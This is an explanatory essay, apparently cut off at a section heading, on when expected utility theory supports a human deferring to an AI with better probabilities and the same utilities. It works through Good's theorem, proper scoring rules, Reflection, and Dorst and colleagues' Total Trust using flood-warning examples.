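# Should a human defer to an AI with better probabilities and the same utility function?

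## Why would expected utility theory tell a human to let an AI decide?

Expected utility theory holds that the rational choice under uncertainty is the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. Economists have often used the theory to describe or predict what people do, and it predicts many real choices wrongly. This section uses it as a theory of how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the theory's faulty predictions do not settle whether people ought to follow it.

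Expected utility theory evaluates choices using two inputs, probabilities and utilities. If an AI has exactly the same utilities as a human but better probabilities, its calculation differs from the human's only in using those better probabilities. It seems to follow that the human should let the AI decide, and should want to.

### States, acts and outcomes

The usual vocabulary for such problems comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which analyses a decision into states, acts and outcomes. A state is a way the world may be, described with nothing relevant left out. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is what happens to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

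In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook breaks it into the bowl, the outcome is a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash in either state. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg.

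How much detail each state describes depends on the problem. Savage compared a world consisting of the one brown egg in a dozen with a world consisting of all twelve eggs. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the smaller world, but it covers 2,048 states of the larger one, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. This level of detail is part of what philosophers and AI researchers call an agent's ontology, the set of states, objects and variables that the agent uses to describe the world and to which it assigns probabilities and utilities.

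Probabilities here are degrees of belief, also called credences. They are numbers from 0 to 1 that obey the probability calculus. The formula for expected utility doesn't require this reading, and some theorists use objective chances instead. Degrees of belief fit this question because a human and an AI looking at the same river can have different ones.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. Most decision theorists now treat these numbers as a measure of preference, which need not be selfish. The order of the numbers is not enough to determine a choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving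 it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act is best. So an AI that scores outcomes from 0 to 1 can have the same utility function as a human who scores them from 0 to 100.

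Savage's theorem gives a reason to assign numerical probabilities and utilities to a person, even though doing so may seem artificial. Torsell (2024) summarises it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. If a person has preferences over a rich enough set of acts, and those preferences meet a few coherence conditions, then there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

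### A flood warning

A human who lives beside a river has to decide whether to stay home tonight or evacuate. Staying is worth 100 if the house stays dry and 0 if it floods. Evacuating is safe but inconvenient, so it is worth 80 either way. The human puts the probability of a flood at 0.1.

| | Flood (0.1) | Dry (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Evacuate | 80 | 80 | 80 |

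Staying wins, 90 to 80. It would go on winning for any flood probability below 0.2, the point at which the two acts tie.

Now suppose there is an AI that forecasts floods using upstream data the human lacks. The human thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will report a flood probability of 0.3 and a 0.8 chance that it will report 0.05. Suppose also that the human would adopt whichever probability the AI reports. The average of the possible reports, weighted by their chances, must then equal the human's current probability, and it does: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. If it didn't, the human would already expect the report to raise or lower their probability on average, and should have changed it in advance.

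If the AI chooses using the human's utilities, it evacuates when its probability is 0.3, because staying is worth only 70 and evacuating is worth 80. It stays when its probability is 0.05, because staying is then worth 95. The human's expected utility from letting the AI decide is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92, which is 2 more than from staying home on the human's own judgement.

In Savage's terms, handing the decision to the AI is itself an act. Representing it only requires states that specify the AI's report as well as the weather.

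| | Flood, report 0.3 | Dry, report 0.3 | Flood, report 0.05 | Dry, report 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's probability | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Stay | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Evacuate | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Let the AI decide | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Over a hundred such nights, there will be ten floods on average, and the AI will miss four of them. It will order twenty evacuations, fourteen of them needless. The human's own plan would have turned out better on those fourteen nights, but deferring to the AI still raises expected utility because each flood escaped gains 80 and each false alarm loses only 20. Over the hundred nights, the gains total 480 and the losses 280, for a net gain of 200, or 2 a night. A perfect forecaster would have raised expected utility to 98.

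All these figures use the human's own probabilities from before the report arrives. The human has to rely on them, even though they are worse than the AI's, because the AI's probability is still unknown and the human won't learn whether the river floods until after choosing. The human also has an opinion about the AI, and can consistently put the probability of a flood at 0.1 while being confident that the AI's probability, whatever it turns out to be, will be a better guide.

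The value of 92 belongs to the plan "do whatever the AI picks", judged before the human learns what the AI picked. Savage treated the choice of a plan, with all its later branches, as a single decision. If the human learns that the AI has chosen to evacuate but keeps their own probability at 0.1, the AI's choice will look like a mistake that loses 10 units of utility. A human who took the AI's reports at face value, as they said they would, would by then have moved to 0.3 and would choose to evacuate too.

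### Good's theorem

The result holds for other numbers too. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or make a free observation first and then choose. By the agent's present probabilities, observing first always has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now.

The proof, which Torsell sets out in full, comes down to a fact about adding up maxima. For each act j and each possible observation k, let f(j, k) be the expected utility of the act given that observation, multiplied by the probability of making the observation. In the flood example, the report of 0.3 contributes 0.2 × 70 = 14 if the human stays and 0.2 × 80 = 16 if the human evacuates. The report of 0.05 contributes 76 for staying and 64 for evacuating. An agent who chooses blind has to pick one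 act and add up its two contributions: 14 + 76 = 90, or 16 + 64 = 80. An agent who observes first can take the larger figure under each report, 16 and then 76, which makes 92. In general,

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because choosing the best act separately for each observation can never do worse than applying one act to all of them.

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the agent observes, because the observation then can't change the choice. If the AI's possible reports had been 0.15 and 0.05, with equal chances, both would have been below 0.2, the probability at which evacuating becomes the better choice. The human would have stayed at home either way, so the AI's report would not have increased expected utility.

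Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence, a figure based on scanty evidence can state that relation as correctly as one based on ample evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Others had reached Good's answer before him. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished, and Savage had given an independent proof in his book. Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 gave two arguments that correspond to two ways of judging the flood example. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of events and concluded that a better-informed bettor will actually win at least as much. In the second, she dropped that assumption and compared only what the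 bettor expects to win, given the bettor's own probabilities. The second is the safer model for a human considering an AI's advice, since the human does not know whether 0.3 and 0.05 match the frequencies.

Good's proof requires the agent to choose by expected utility and to revise beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities the agent already held conditional on what the observation shows. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents who learn things without becoming certain of them. The proof also requires that getting the information not lower utility at all. If consulting the AI lowered utility by 3 units, the 92 would fall to 89, and the human would do better to stay at home and not ask. Making the observation also must not alter the events on which success depends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's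 Theorem*, calls the general conclusion false and looks for the problem in what the proof presupposes. These limits don't undermine the case for consulting a forecast that is easy to obtain, private and unable to affect the river.

Good's theorem also doesn't directly cover letting an AI decide, because Good's agent learns something and then chooses, while a human who defers may never see the AI's report. This makes no difference in the flood example, because the AI does exactly what the human would have done after reading the report. Most of the assumptions behind the argument are there to guarantee that the AI's choice matches the human's in other cases too.

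### The argument and its premises

1. The AI's probabilities are better than the human's.
2. The AI has the same utility function as the human.
3. The probabilities and utilities of both range over the same states and outcomes.
4. The AI chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
5. Nothing else about who decides matters to the human.

Therefore the human should prefer that the AI decide.

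This argument is valid only if "better" in the first premise implies that the human, judging in advance, expects to do at least as well by acting on the AI's probabilities as by acting on their own. That holds if the human would adopt any probability the AI reports, but a weaker condition called Total Trust is enough.

The third premise is separate from the second because a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes under some description, and an AI that represents the river by discharge rates and soil saturation may have no variable that corresponds to "my house is dry". The fourth premise is needed because an AI could have excellent probabilities and the human's exact utilities but always pick the act with the least bad worst case. The worst case of staying is 0 and the worst case of evacuating is 80, so this AI would evacuate every night regardless of its forecast. Letting it decide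 would give the human an expected utility of 80, which is 10 less than the human gets by deciding alone.

The argument draws on an old idea in writing about superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "principle of epistemic deference" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than those of humans, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. By itself, this principle supports only the first premise, because it concerns beliefs, and a superintelligence could be right about everything and still have different goals from humans.

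In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that humans could delegate many decisions to a superintelligence because it would be better than they are at working out which policies lead to which results and which means best serve given aims. He thought it could also help with the aims, since people unsure how to value an outcome could ask it to estimate how they would have valued the outcome after very long and careful thought. But he insisted that the choice of the system's top-level goal is of the utmost importance, and that being able to defer is no reason for complacency about it. Later work also considers deference to AI on more ordinary matters. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange asks when people should prefer an AI's output to the judgement of human experts, and argues that some AI systems have proved reliable enough to count as epistemic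 authorities.

### Deciding for oneself

A person can accept the first four premises and still refuse the conclusion by rejecting the fifth. Many people care who makes a decision as well as how it turns out. They may want their lives to be their own work, or may fear losing the ability to decide if they stop practising it. Someone who holds an office may owe it to others to decide in person and to answer for the result. Hardly anyone would feel this way about a flood forecast, but plenty of people would rather choose their own career or spouse even if a machine would choose much better.

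Covaci (2019) starts from the observation that deferring to a professor about physics seems fine, while deferring to a reliable moral expert about whether capital punishment is wrong strikes many people as a mistake. Covaci looks for reasons that would explain this difference without doubting the expert's reliability, and defends the view that there is something problematic about forming moral beliefs, or acting, on another's say-so. If that is right, an AI's better probabilities cannot remove the objection to deferring to it on moral questions, because the objection does not depend on accuracy.

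Expected utility theory can accommodate much of this. Savage let outcomes include anything the person could care about, and "dry, on my own decision" may be a better outcome than "dry, on the AI's". Suppose that giving up the decision lowers the human's utility by d, whatever the weather. Letting the AI decide is then worth 92 − d, and the human should refuse whenever d is more than 2. On a night when the forecast mattered more, d would have to be larger to justify refusing. Someone who considers self-government a right that no gain in expected utility could outweigh will reject this framing, and for them the argument fails at the fifth premise however good the AI becomes. For everyone else, the size of d matters, and so does the reason for handing over the choice at all. If there is time to read the AI's report before the water rises, the human can get the whole 92 and still make the decision.

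## What must "better probabilities" mean for deferring to pay?

The argument's first premise is that the AI's probabilities are better than the human's. People usually compare forecasters by scoring each forecast against what happened and averaging the scores. An AI can have a much better average score than the human and still make worse decisions.

### A better score and worse decisions

Suppose the river is more dangerous than in the earlier example. On half the days the true risk of a flood is 0.3, and on the other half it is 0.9. The human's forecasts for the two kinds of day are 0.25 and 0.5, and the AI's are 0.15 and 0.9. The utilities of staying and evacuating are unchanged, so evacuating is better whenever the risk is above 0.2.

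| True risk | Human's forecast | Human's choice | Value | AI's forecast | AI's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | Evacuate | 80 | 0.15 | Stay | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Evacuate | 80 | 0.9 | Evacuate | 80 |
| Average | | | 80 | | | 75 |

The Brier score, the best-known measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a flood as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better. Over many days, a forecaster's average score is the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true risk, plus an amount due to chance that is the same for everyone. The mean squared distance is 0.081 for the human and 0.011 for the AI, so the AI is far more accurate by this measure. However, the AI's choices are worth 75 on average, while the human's are worth 80.

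The human's larger error, a forecast of 0.5 when the risk is 0.9, does no harm because evacuating is better at both probabilities. The AI's error is smaller, but its forecast of 0.15 when the risk is 0.3 is below the evacuation threshold of 0.2, so a human who defers stays home on days when leaving would be better. If evacuating were worth 40 instead of 80, the threshold would be 0.6 and the AI would do better than the human. The human would stay home every day, for an average of 40, while the AI would evacuate on high-risk days and average 55.

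Choosing the accuracy measure more carefully doesn't remove the problem. The Brier score is already a proper scoring rule, which means that a person expects the best score by reporting their real probabilities. Many natural measures lack this property. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of a ball drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. If we measure error by adding up the plain distances between forecasts and facts, a person who gives every colour a probability of 0 has a total error of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives each colour 1/3 has a total error of 4/3. This measure rewards forecasts that everyone knows to be wrong. With squared distances the totals are 1 and 2/3, so the sensible forecast has the lower error. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a forecaster a penalty equal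 to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It also puts the AI well ahead in the flood example.

### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, explains how a forecaster can have the better score and make the worse decisions. His method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two acts as special cases. A proper scoring rule is a weighted average of how well a forecast would have served in many such choices, so a forecaster can do better on average and still do worse in some of them.

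Each choice between two acts has a threshold c, the probability at which the better act changes. In the flood decision, an unnecessary evacuation loses 20 and a missed flood loses 80, so c is 0.2 and the two losses are in the ratio c to 1 − c. On this scale, a forecast used at threshold c loses c if it is above the threshold and no flood comes, 1 − c if it is below the threshold and a flood comes, and nothing otherwise. The weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is a proper scoring rule. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is such a sum.

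*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score. If the forecast is x and the day turns out dry, the forecast incurs a penalty of c at every threshold c below x. With a constant weight of 2, the total penalty is the integral of 2c from 0 to x, which is x². If the river floods, the same calculation gives (1 − x)².

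On days with a true risk of 0.3, the AI's forecast of 0.15 leads to the wrong choice at every threshold between 0.15 and 0.3, while the human's forecast of 0.25 does so only between 0.25 and 0.3. On days with a true risk of 0.9, the AI makes no mistakes and the human chooses wrongly at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. The human therefore does better at thresholds between 0.15 and 0.25, the AI does better between 0.5 and 0.9, and they do equally well elsewhere. The AI has the better Brier score because that score weights all thresholds equally, and the range where the AI does better is wider and includes larger losses. But the house by the river has a threshold of 0.2, which is in the range where the human does better. A scoring rule that gave thresholds between 0.15 and 0.25 ten times as much weight as the rest would also be proper, and the human would score better under it, with an average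 excess loss of 0.081 against the AI's 0.101.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this way of breaking up a score to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, which Schervish later generalised. The weights behind familiar scores differ a great deal. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of merging several forecasts, gives the weight behind the logarithmic score as 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. This score therefore matters most to someone whose decisions depend on very small or very large probabilities. The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a classifier tells positive cases from negative ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure also averages over decisions, in proportions that the paper considers undesirable.

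*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scoring rules often rank the same forecasts differently, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one rule. Levinstein argues that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely may use that probability to decide whether to carry an umbrella, whether to drive or walk, or whether to accept a bet. The rule should weight each kind of decision by how likely it is and how much depends on it.

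Researchers have begun to choose weights this way for AI systems. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests a rule for scoring AI agents' reports of how likely they are to complete a task. The rule puts more weight on low thresholds to penalise confident reports on tasks that then fail. Its weight at threshold c is proportional to c(1 − c)³, which is greatest at c = 0.25. Even this rule would rank the AI above the human in the flood example, because the human's error on the dangerous days is so large.

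A good average score therefore justifies deferring only if the human's decisions are spread over thresholds roughly as the score assumes. For one known decision, the human needs to know how well the AI does at that decision's threshold. If the human can't list the decisions in advance, the AI has to do at least as well as the human at every threshold.

The comparison so far has also relied on the true risks. The human doesn't know these, so they have to judge beforehand what probabilities the AI is likely to have and how well those will match the facts. Philosophers have proposed several principles that this judgement should satisfy for the human to count as deferring.

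### Reflection

Let H be the human's probabilities and A the AI's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. The principle called Reflection requires that, for every proposition q and every set of probabilities r that the AI might have,

H(q | A = r) = r(q).

Reflection holds when a human who learns the AI's probabilities adopts exactly those probabilities. The human in the original flood example satisfied Reflection, moving to 0.3 or 0.05 as soon as the report came in. If Reflection holds, the human would agree with the AI's choice after reading its report, so by Good's theorem deferring never lowers expected utility.

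A weaker version of the principle covers what the human does on learning the AI's probability for one proposition at a time. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* examines when the two versions differ, starting with an example from Haim Gaifman. Three equally likely states form a circle, and in each state the expert gives probability 1/2 to the actual state and 1/2 to the next one round. Someone who gives each state 1/3 can adopt any single probability they learn from this expert. But the expert's full set of probabilities is different in each state, so someone who learns the full set knows which state is actual and should not adopt the expert's 1/2 for it. Gallow proves that the two versions differ only in circles like this one, with three or more states. These exceptions disappear if we split each state in two according to the toss of an unrelated coin. He concludes that philosophers can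 treat the two versions as equivalent.

Gaifman's expert is also what philosophers call a modest expert, one that is not certain that its own probabilities are the expert ones. Dorst's *Evidence* illustrates the trouble this causes with two people who have the same evidence, one of whom is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert. The other person thinks they are equally likely to be the expert. Suppose the second person learns that the expert, whoever that is, gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, the second person should adopt 0.5. But Imani gives that claim a probability of 1, so she can't be the expert, and the right probability is 0.

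The same conflict arises with every modest expert. Once the human learns that the expert's probabilities are r, the human is certain of that fact. But if the expert is modest, r itself gives that fact a probability below 1, so the human cannot adopt r in full. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that Reflection makes it impossible to defer to an expert while leaving open that the expert might be modest.

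An AI would be modest in this sense if it had imperfect access to its own probabilities. Modesty could also arise if the human had two flood models and planned to follow the more reliable one, but neither was certain to be the more reliable. It would be odd if a small doubt of this kind made it irrational to use the forecast.

### New Reflection and the anti-expert

The most popular repair is a principle called New Reflection:

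H(q | A = r) = r(q | A = r).

Under New Reflection, a human who learns the expert's probabilities adopts the probabilities that the expert would have after learning the same thing. This removes the contradiction. In the panel example, the second member would be certain of being the expert after learning what the expert thinks, so under New Reflection the human should be certain of it too.

Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too weak, using an expert that is always on the wrong side. In a case like this, the human thinks there is a 0.5 probability of a flood tomorrow, and the AI gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever outcome will happen, a flood or a dry day. Anyone who knows this pattern can work out from the AI's probabilities whether there will be a flood. New Reflection therefore holds, because both the human and the AI would be certain of the truth on learning those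 probabilities.

But nobody should defer to this AI. Suppose the human must bet on one side, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The human expects to break even whichever side they pick. The AI will always pick the wrong side, so a human who defers to it is certain to lose 1.

This AI also passes a test from the first flood example, where the human's probability had to equal the average of the AI's possible reports. The human considers reports of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, and their average is 0.5, the human's own probability. That test follows from Reflection, but passing it is no evidence that the AI is worth deferring to.

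### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues start instead from what the human wants out of deference. They say that a person values an expert if, for every decision problem, the person expects at least as much utility from using the expert's probabilities to choose an act as from any act chosen without the expert. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They then look for the weakest condition on probabilities that guarantees that a person values an expert.

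The condition is Total Trust. Let X be any quantity that has a number for its value in each state, such as the depth of the river or the utility of staying home. A person's estimate of X is its average value, weighted by that person's probabilities. If H(X) is the human's estimate and A(X) is the AI's, then Total Trust requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

H(X | A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

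Under Total Trust, if the human learns that the AI's estimate of a quantity X is at least t, the human's own estimate of X becomes at least t too. Applying the rule to the negative of X shows that the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Total Trust also covers probabilities, because the probability of a flood is the estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't.

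The AI with the better Brier score at the start of this section fails this condition for a human who knows how its forecasts relate to the true risks. When the AI's probability of a flood is at most 0.15, this human's probability is 0.3. The human could still use the AI by reading its 0.15 as 0.3, but they would then be combining its forecast with their own knowledge rather than deferring to it.

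Total Trust can hold even when Reflection fails. Suppose again that the human thinks the probability of a flood is 0.5. This time, the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dry day if the day will be dry, and 0.8 to a flood if the river will flood.

| Actual state | Human's probability | AI's probability of dry | AI's probability of flood | AI's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stay | 100 |
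| Flood | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Evacuate | 80 |

The AI is modest, because on a dry day it gives a flood a 0.1 chance and therefore gives a 0.1 chance to its own probabilities being those in the second row. Reflection also fails, because a human who learns that the AI gives a flood 0.1 can infer that the day will be dry and should give a flood 0. But the AI is closer to the truth than the human in both states. A human deciding alone would evacuate and get 80, while letting the AI decide has an expected utility of 90.

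Total Trust holds here for every quantity X, as two cases show. If the AI's estimate of X would be at least t in both states, the human learns nothing from hearing that it is at least t. The human's estimate is a weighted average of the AI's two possible estimates, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7, so it is also at least t. If the AI's estimate reaches t in only one state, the human learns which state is actual. Since the AI leans towards the truth but not all the way, the actual value of X is then at least as high as the AI's estimate.

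In this example, the AI's possible probabilities for a dry day average 0.55, while the human's probability is 0.5. So an AI can fail the averaging test and still deserve total trust.

### Why single probabilities are not enough

Dorst had earlier proposed a simpler principle, which requires only that when the human learns that the expert's probability for a proposition is at least t, the human's own probability becomes at least t. Trusting the expert's probabilities in this way, and even its conditional probabilities, does not guarantee good decisions. Dorst and colleagues used computational methods to find a counterexample with three states. In the table below, each row gives the AI's probabilities for the three states if that row's state is the actual one. The last two columns give the payoff of a bet and the AI's estimate of that payoff.

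| Actual state | Human's probability | AI's probabilities for states 1, 2, 3 | Payoff of the bet | AI's estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The human in this example trusts the AI about the probability of every proposition, conditional or not. But the AI will accept the bet whatever happens, and the human estimates its value at −0.26, so the human would do better to turn it down.

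We can picture the gap by representing any set of probabilities over three states as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in each state. The claim that the AI's estimate of some quantity is at least t picks out the points on one side of a straight line. Claims about the probability of a single proposition give only lines parallel to a side of the triangle, and claims about conditional probabilities add lines through a corner. The bet above corresponds to a line of neither kind, with the human on one side and all three of the AI's possible positions on the other. Total Trust covers every straight line.

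### The proof of the equivalence

The central theorem of Dorst and colleagues is that a person values an expert if and only if they totally trust it. So if a human doesn't totally trust an AI, there is at least one possible decision problem where they expect the AI's choice to be worse than their own.

This half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose Total Trust fails. Then for some quantity X and some number t, the AI's estimate of X may be at least t, but the human's estimate of X, given that fact, would be below t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. If the payment is close enough to t, the AI will choose X exactly when its estimate is at least t. In those cases the human expects X to be worth less than the payment, so the human expects to do better by always taking the payment. The flood decision has this form, with evacuating as the fixed payment.

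For the other half, suppose that a human totally trusts the AI but still expects to gain by ignoring it and doing some fixed act. Then in at least one state the AI must also expect a gain from doing that act instead of following its advice. Otherwise its estimate of the gain would be zero or less in every state, and by Total Trust the human's estimate would be zero or less too. A modest AI can expect to gain by overriding its own advice, because it is uncertain what that advice is.

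For each state, calculate how much the AI in that state expects to gain from always doing the act it recommends there instead of following its own advice. Let m be the largest of these gains and K the act that produces it. In a state where the AI recommends a different act, it expects a smaller gain from K than from that act, whose gain is at most m, so it puts K's gain below m. If the human learns that the AI puts K's gain at m or more, the human can therefore infer that the AI is recommending K. Doing K is then the same as following the AI, so the human's estimate of the gain is zero although the AI's is at least m, which contradicts Total Trust. This sketch assumes that the AI always has a single best act, and the full proof deals with ties.

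Dorst and colleagues also give a test that needs only a list of the sets of probabilities the AI might have. Each set has an informed version, which is the set of probabilities the AI would have if it learned that the original set was its own. The human totally trusts the AI if each set is a weighted average of its informed version and the other sets on the list, and the human's own probabilities are a weighted average of the sets on the list. The modest forecaster passes because its 0.9 for a dry day lies between 1, the informed value, and 0.2, the other possibility. The anti-expert fails because its 0.2 for a dry day would have to lie between 1 and 0.8. When there are more states, small differences can decide the result. In one of their three-state examples, moving 1/16 of the AI's probability from one false state to another turns an expert that some people could totally trust into one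 that nobody could.

### Accuracy on every measure

Total Trust also has an equivalent that doesn't mention decisions. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if they expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own estimate to do better than any other particular number, which extends proper scoring rules from probabilities to estimates of any quantity. The result is weaker if we measure only the accuracy of probabilities. Levinstein proved earlier that expecting the expert to do at least as well on every standard proper scoring rule amounts only to trusting its probabilities for single propositions, and the bet with three states shows that such trust is not enough.

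Expecting the AI to have a better Brier score is not enough to make deferring pay on every bet. Dorst and colleagues describe a human who gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In state 3, the AI has the same probabilities as the human. In states 1 and 2, it correctly rules out state 3 but gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, while the human would give it 0.8 after learning that state 3 was ruled out. The human expects the AI to have a better Brier score than their own on every proposition. For state 1, they expect 0.165 for the AI and 0.24 for themselves. But if a bet costs 0.85 and pays 1 in state 1, the AI will accept it whenever it gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and the human expects to lose 0.05 each time it does.

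Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an expert to be more accurate is no longer equivalent to wanting the expert to decide. Dorst and colleagues take the equivalence as a reason to accept many measures. They leave open whether people may choose freely among these measures, whether one is correct but we can't be sure which, or whether there is no fact about which is correct. A human considering an AI's help has a more practical reason to look at many measures, since each corresponds to a different mix of decisions the AI might have to make.

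Dorst and colleagues measure the accuracy of an expert's estimates one quantity at a time, but a person deciding whether to defer may want one score for everything the expert believes. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers how to define such overall scores and whether the equivalence with Total Trust can be proved for them directly.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the human and the AI share the same states and utilities, as the argument's premises require. A later section covers how much the utilities may differ. The decision problems include every decision that depends on those states, although most real experts deserve trust only on some topics.

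Both parties must also have precise probabilities. The theorems don't cover a human who can say only that the risk of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.3. Staying would be better at one end of that range and evacuating at the other, so the human's expected utility would not determine the better choice, and there would be no single figure to compare with the AI's choice. Dorst calls precision an idealisation, like the frictionless planes of physics.

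The proofs assume that there are finitely many states. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) shows that without this assumption, trusting an expert doesn't imply valuing its decisions, or vice versa. In one example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the expert learns only that it takes at least n. For each positive whole number i, there is a bet that pays 2ⁱ if there are more than i tosses and nothing otherwise. A novice who knows this set-up totally trusts the expert. But when there are n tosses, bet n is among the expert's best options, and an expert who always picks it wins nothing, because bet n pays only if there are more than n tosses. Every bet has a positive expected payoff for the novice, who would therefore do better to pick one and ignore the expert.

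This example needs infinitely many bets and payoffs without an upper limit. Weatherson's example in the other direction, where the novice values the expert without totally trusting it, has neither, but it depends on a state with probability zero, in which the coin never lands tails. Neither case looks much like a flood warning, and Weatherson grants that models with unlimited payoffs lead to odd results elsewhere. He also warns against dismissing infinite models because people are finite. A scientist who treats a measurement as normally distributed is using infinitely many possible values, and this may describe the scientist's thinking better than a long finite list would. River levels are usually treated the same way.

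Another of Weatherson's results, which needs only three states, shows that a better-informed adviser can achieve a lower expected gain. This matters because the common reason for thinking that an AI's probabilities are better is that the AI has more information. Suppose the states are equally likely and a bet pays 3, 9 and −6 in states 1, 2 and 3. With no information, accepting the bet has an expected gain of 2. The better-informed adviser rules out only state 2 in state 1, and knows the state in states 2 and 3. This adviser accepts only in state 2, for an expected gain of 3. The less informed adviser rules out nothing in state 1, rules out only state 1 in state 2, and knows the state in state 3. That adviser accepts in states 1 and 2, for an expected gain of 4.

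Both advisers are worth following for someone with no information, but the one who always knows at least as much as the other does worse, because both can fail to notice what they haven't learned. In state 1, the better-informed adviser could have ruled out state 3 by reasoning that they would know if they were in it. When experts never overlook such facts, a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that the better-informed one is at least as good a guide in every decision.

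### Deferring to more than one expert

A human who regards two AIs as experts on flooding might naturally plan to settle on a number between their forecasts when they differ. This plan conflicts with applying Reflection to each AI separately. Weatherson reports a 2018 proof by Dmitri Gallow that nobody can adopt each of two experts' probabilities when hearing it alone, expect that the experts might disagree, and plan to use a fixed weighted average when they do. Snow Zhang has since extended the result to any plan that always gives a number strictly between the two, provided each expert has only finitely many possible forecasts.

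To see why, suppose the highest number either AI could report is 0.6, and the human adopts the shared number when the two AIs agree and a number in between when they don't. If the first AI reports 0.6, the second must report 0.6 or less, so after hearing both, the human will end up at 0.6 or below. If there is any chance of ending up below, the human's probability after hearing only the first AI's 0.6 must already be less than 0.6, so the human is not taking that report at face value. To take it at face value, the human needs the second AI always to report 0.6 when the first does. Repeating the argument for the next highest number, and so on down, shows that the two AIs can never disagree.

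Weatherson shows that Zhang's result also depends on finiteness. He describes three independent, normally distributed quantities and asks whether their sum is positive. One expert knows the first quantity and the other knows the sum of the first two, but a coin toss hidden from the novice decided which expert is which. The novice can adopt either expert's probability after hearing it alone, but ends up strictly between the two after hearing both. The weights depend on what the experts say. If one expert reports 0.75 and the other reports something closer to 0.5, the novice moves most of the way towards 0.75, because the expert with the more extreme probability is more likely to be the better informed one.

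## How can a human tell whether an AI's probabilities are better?

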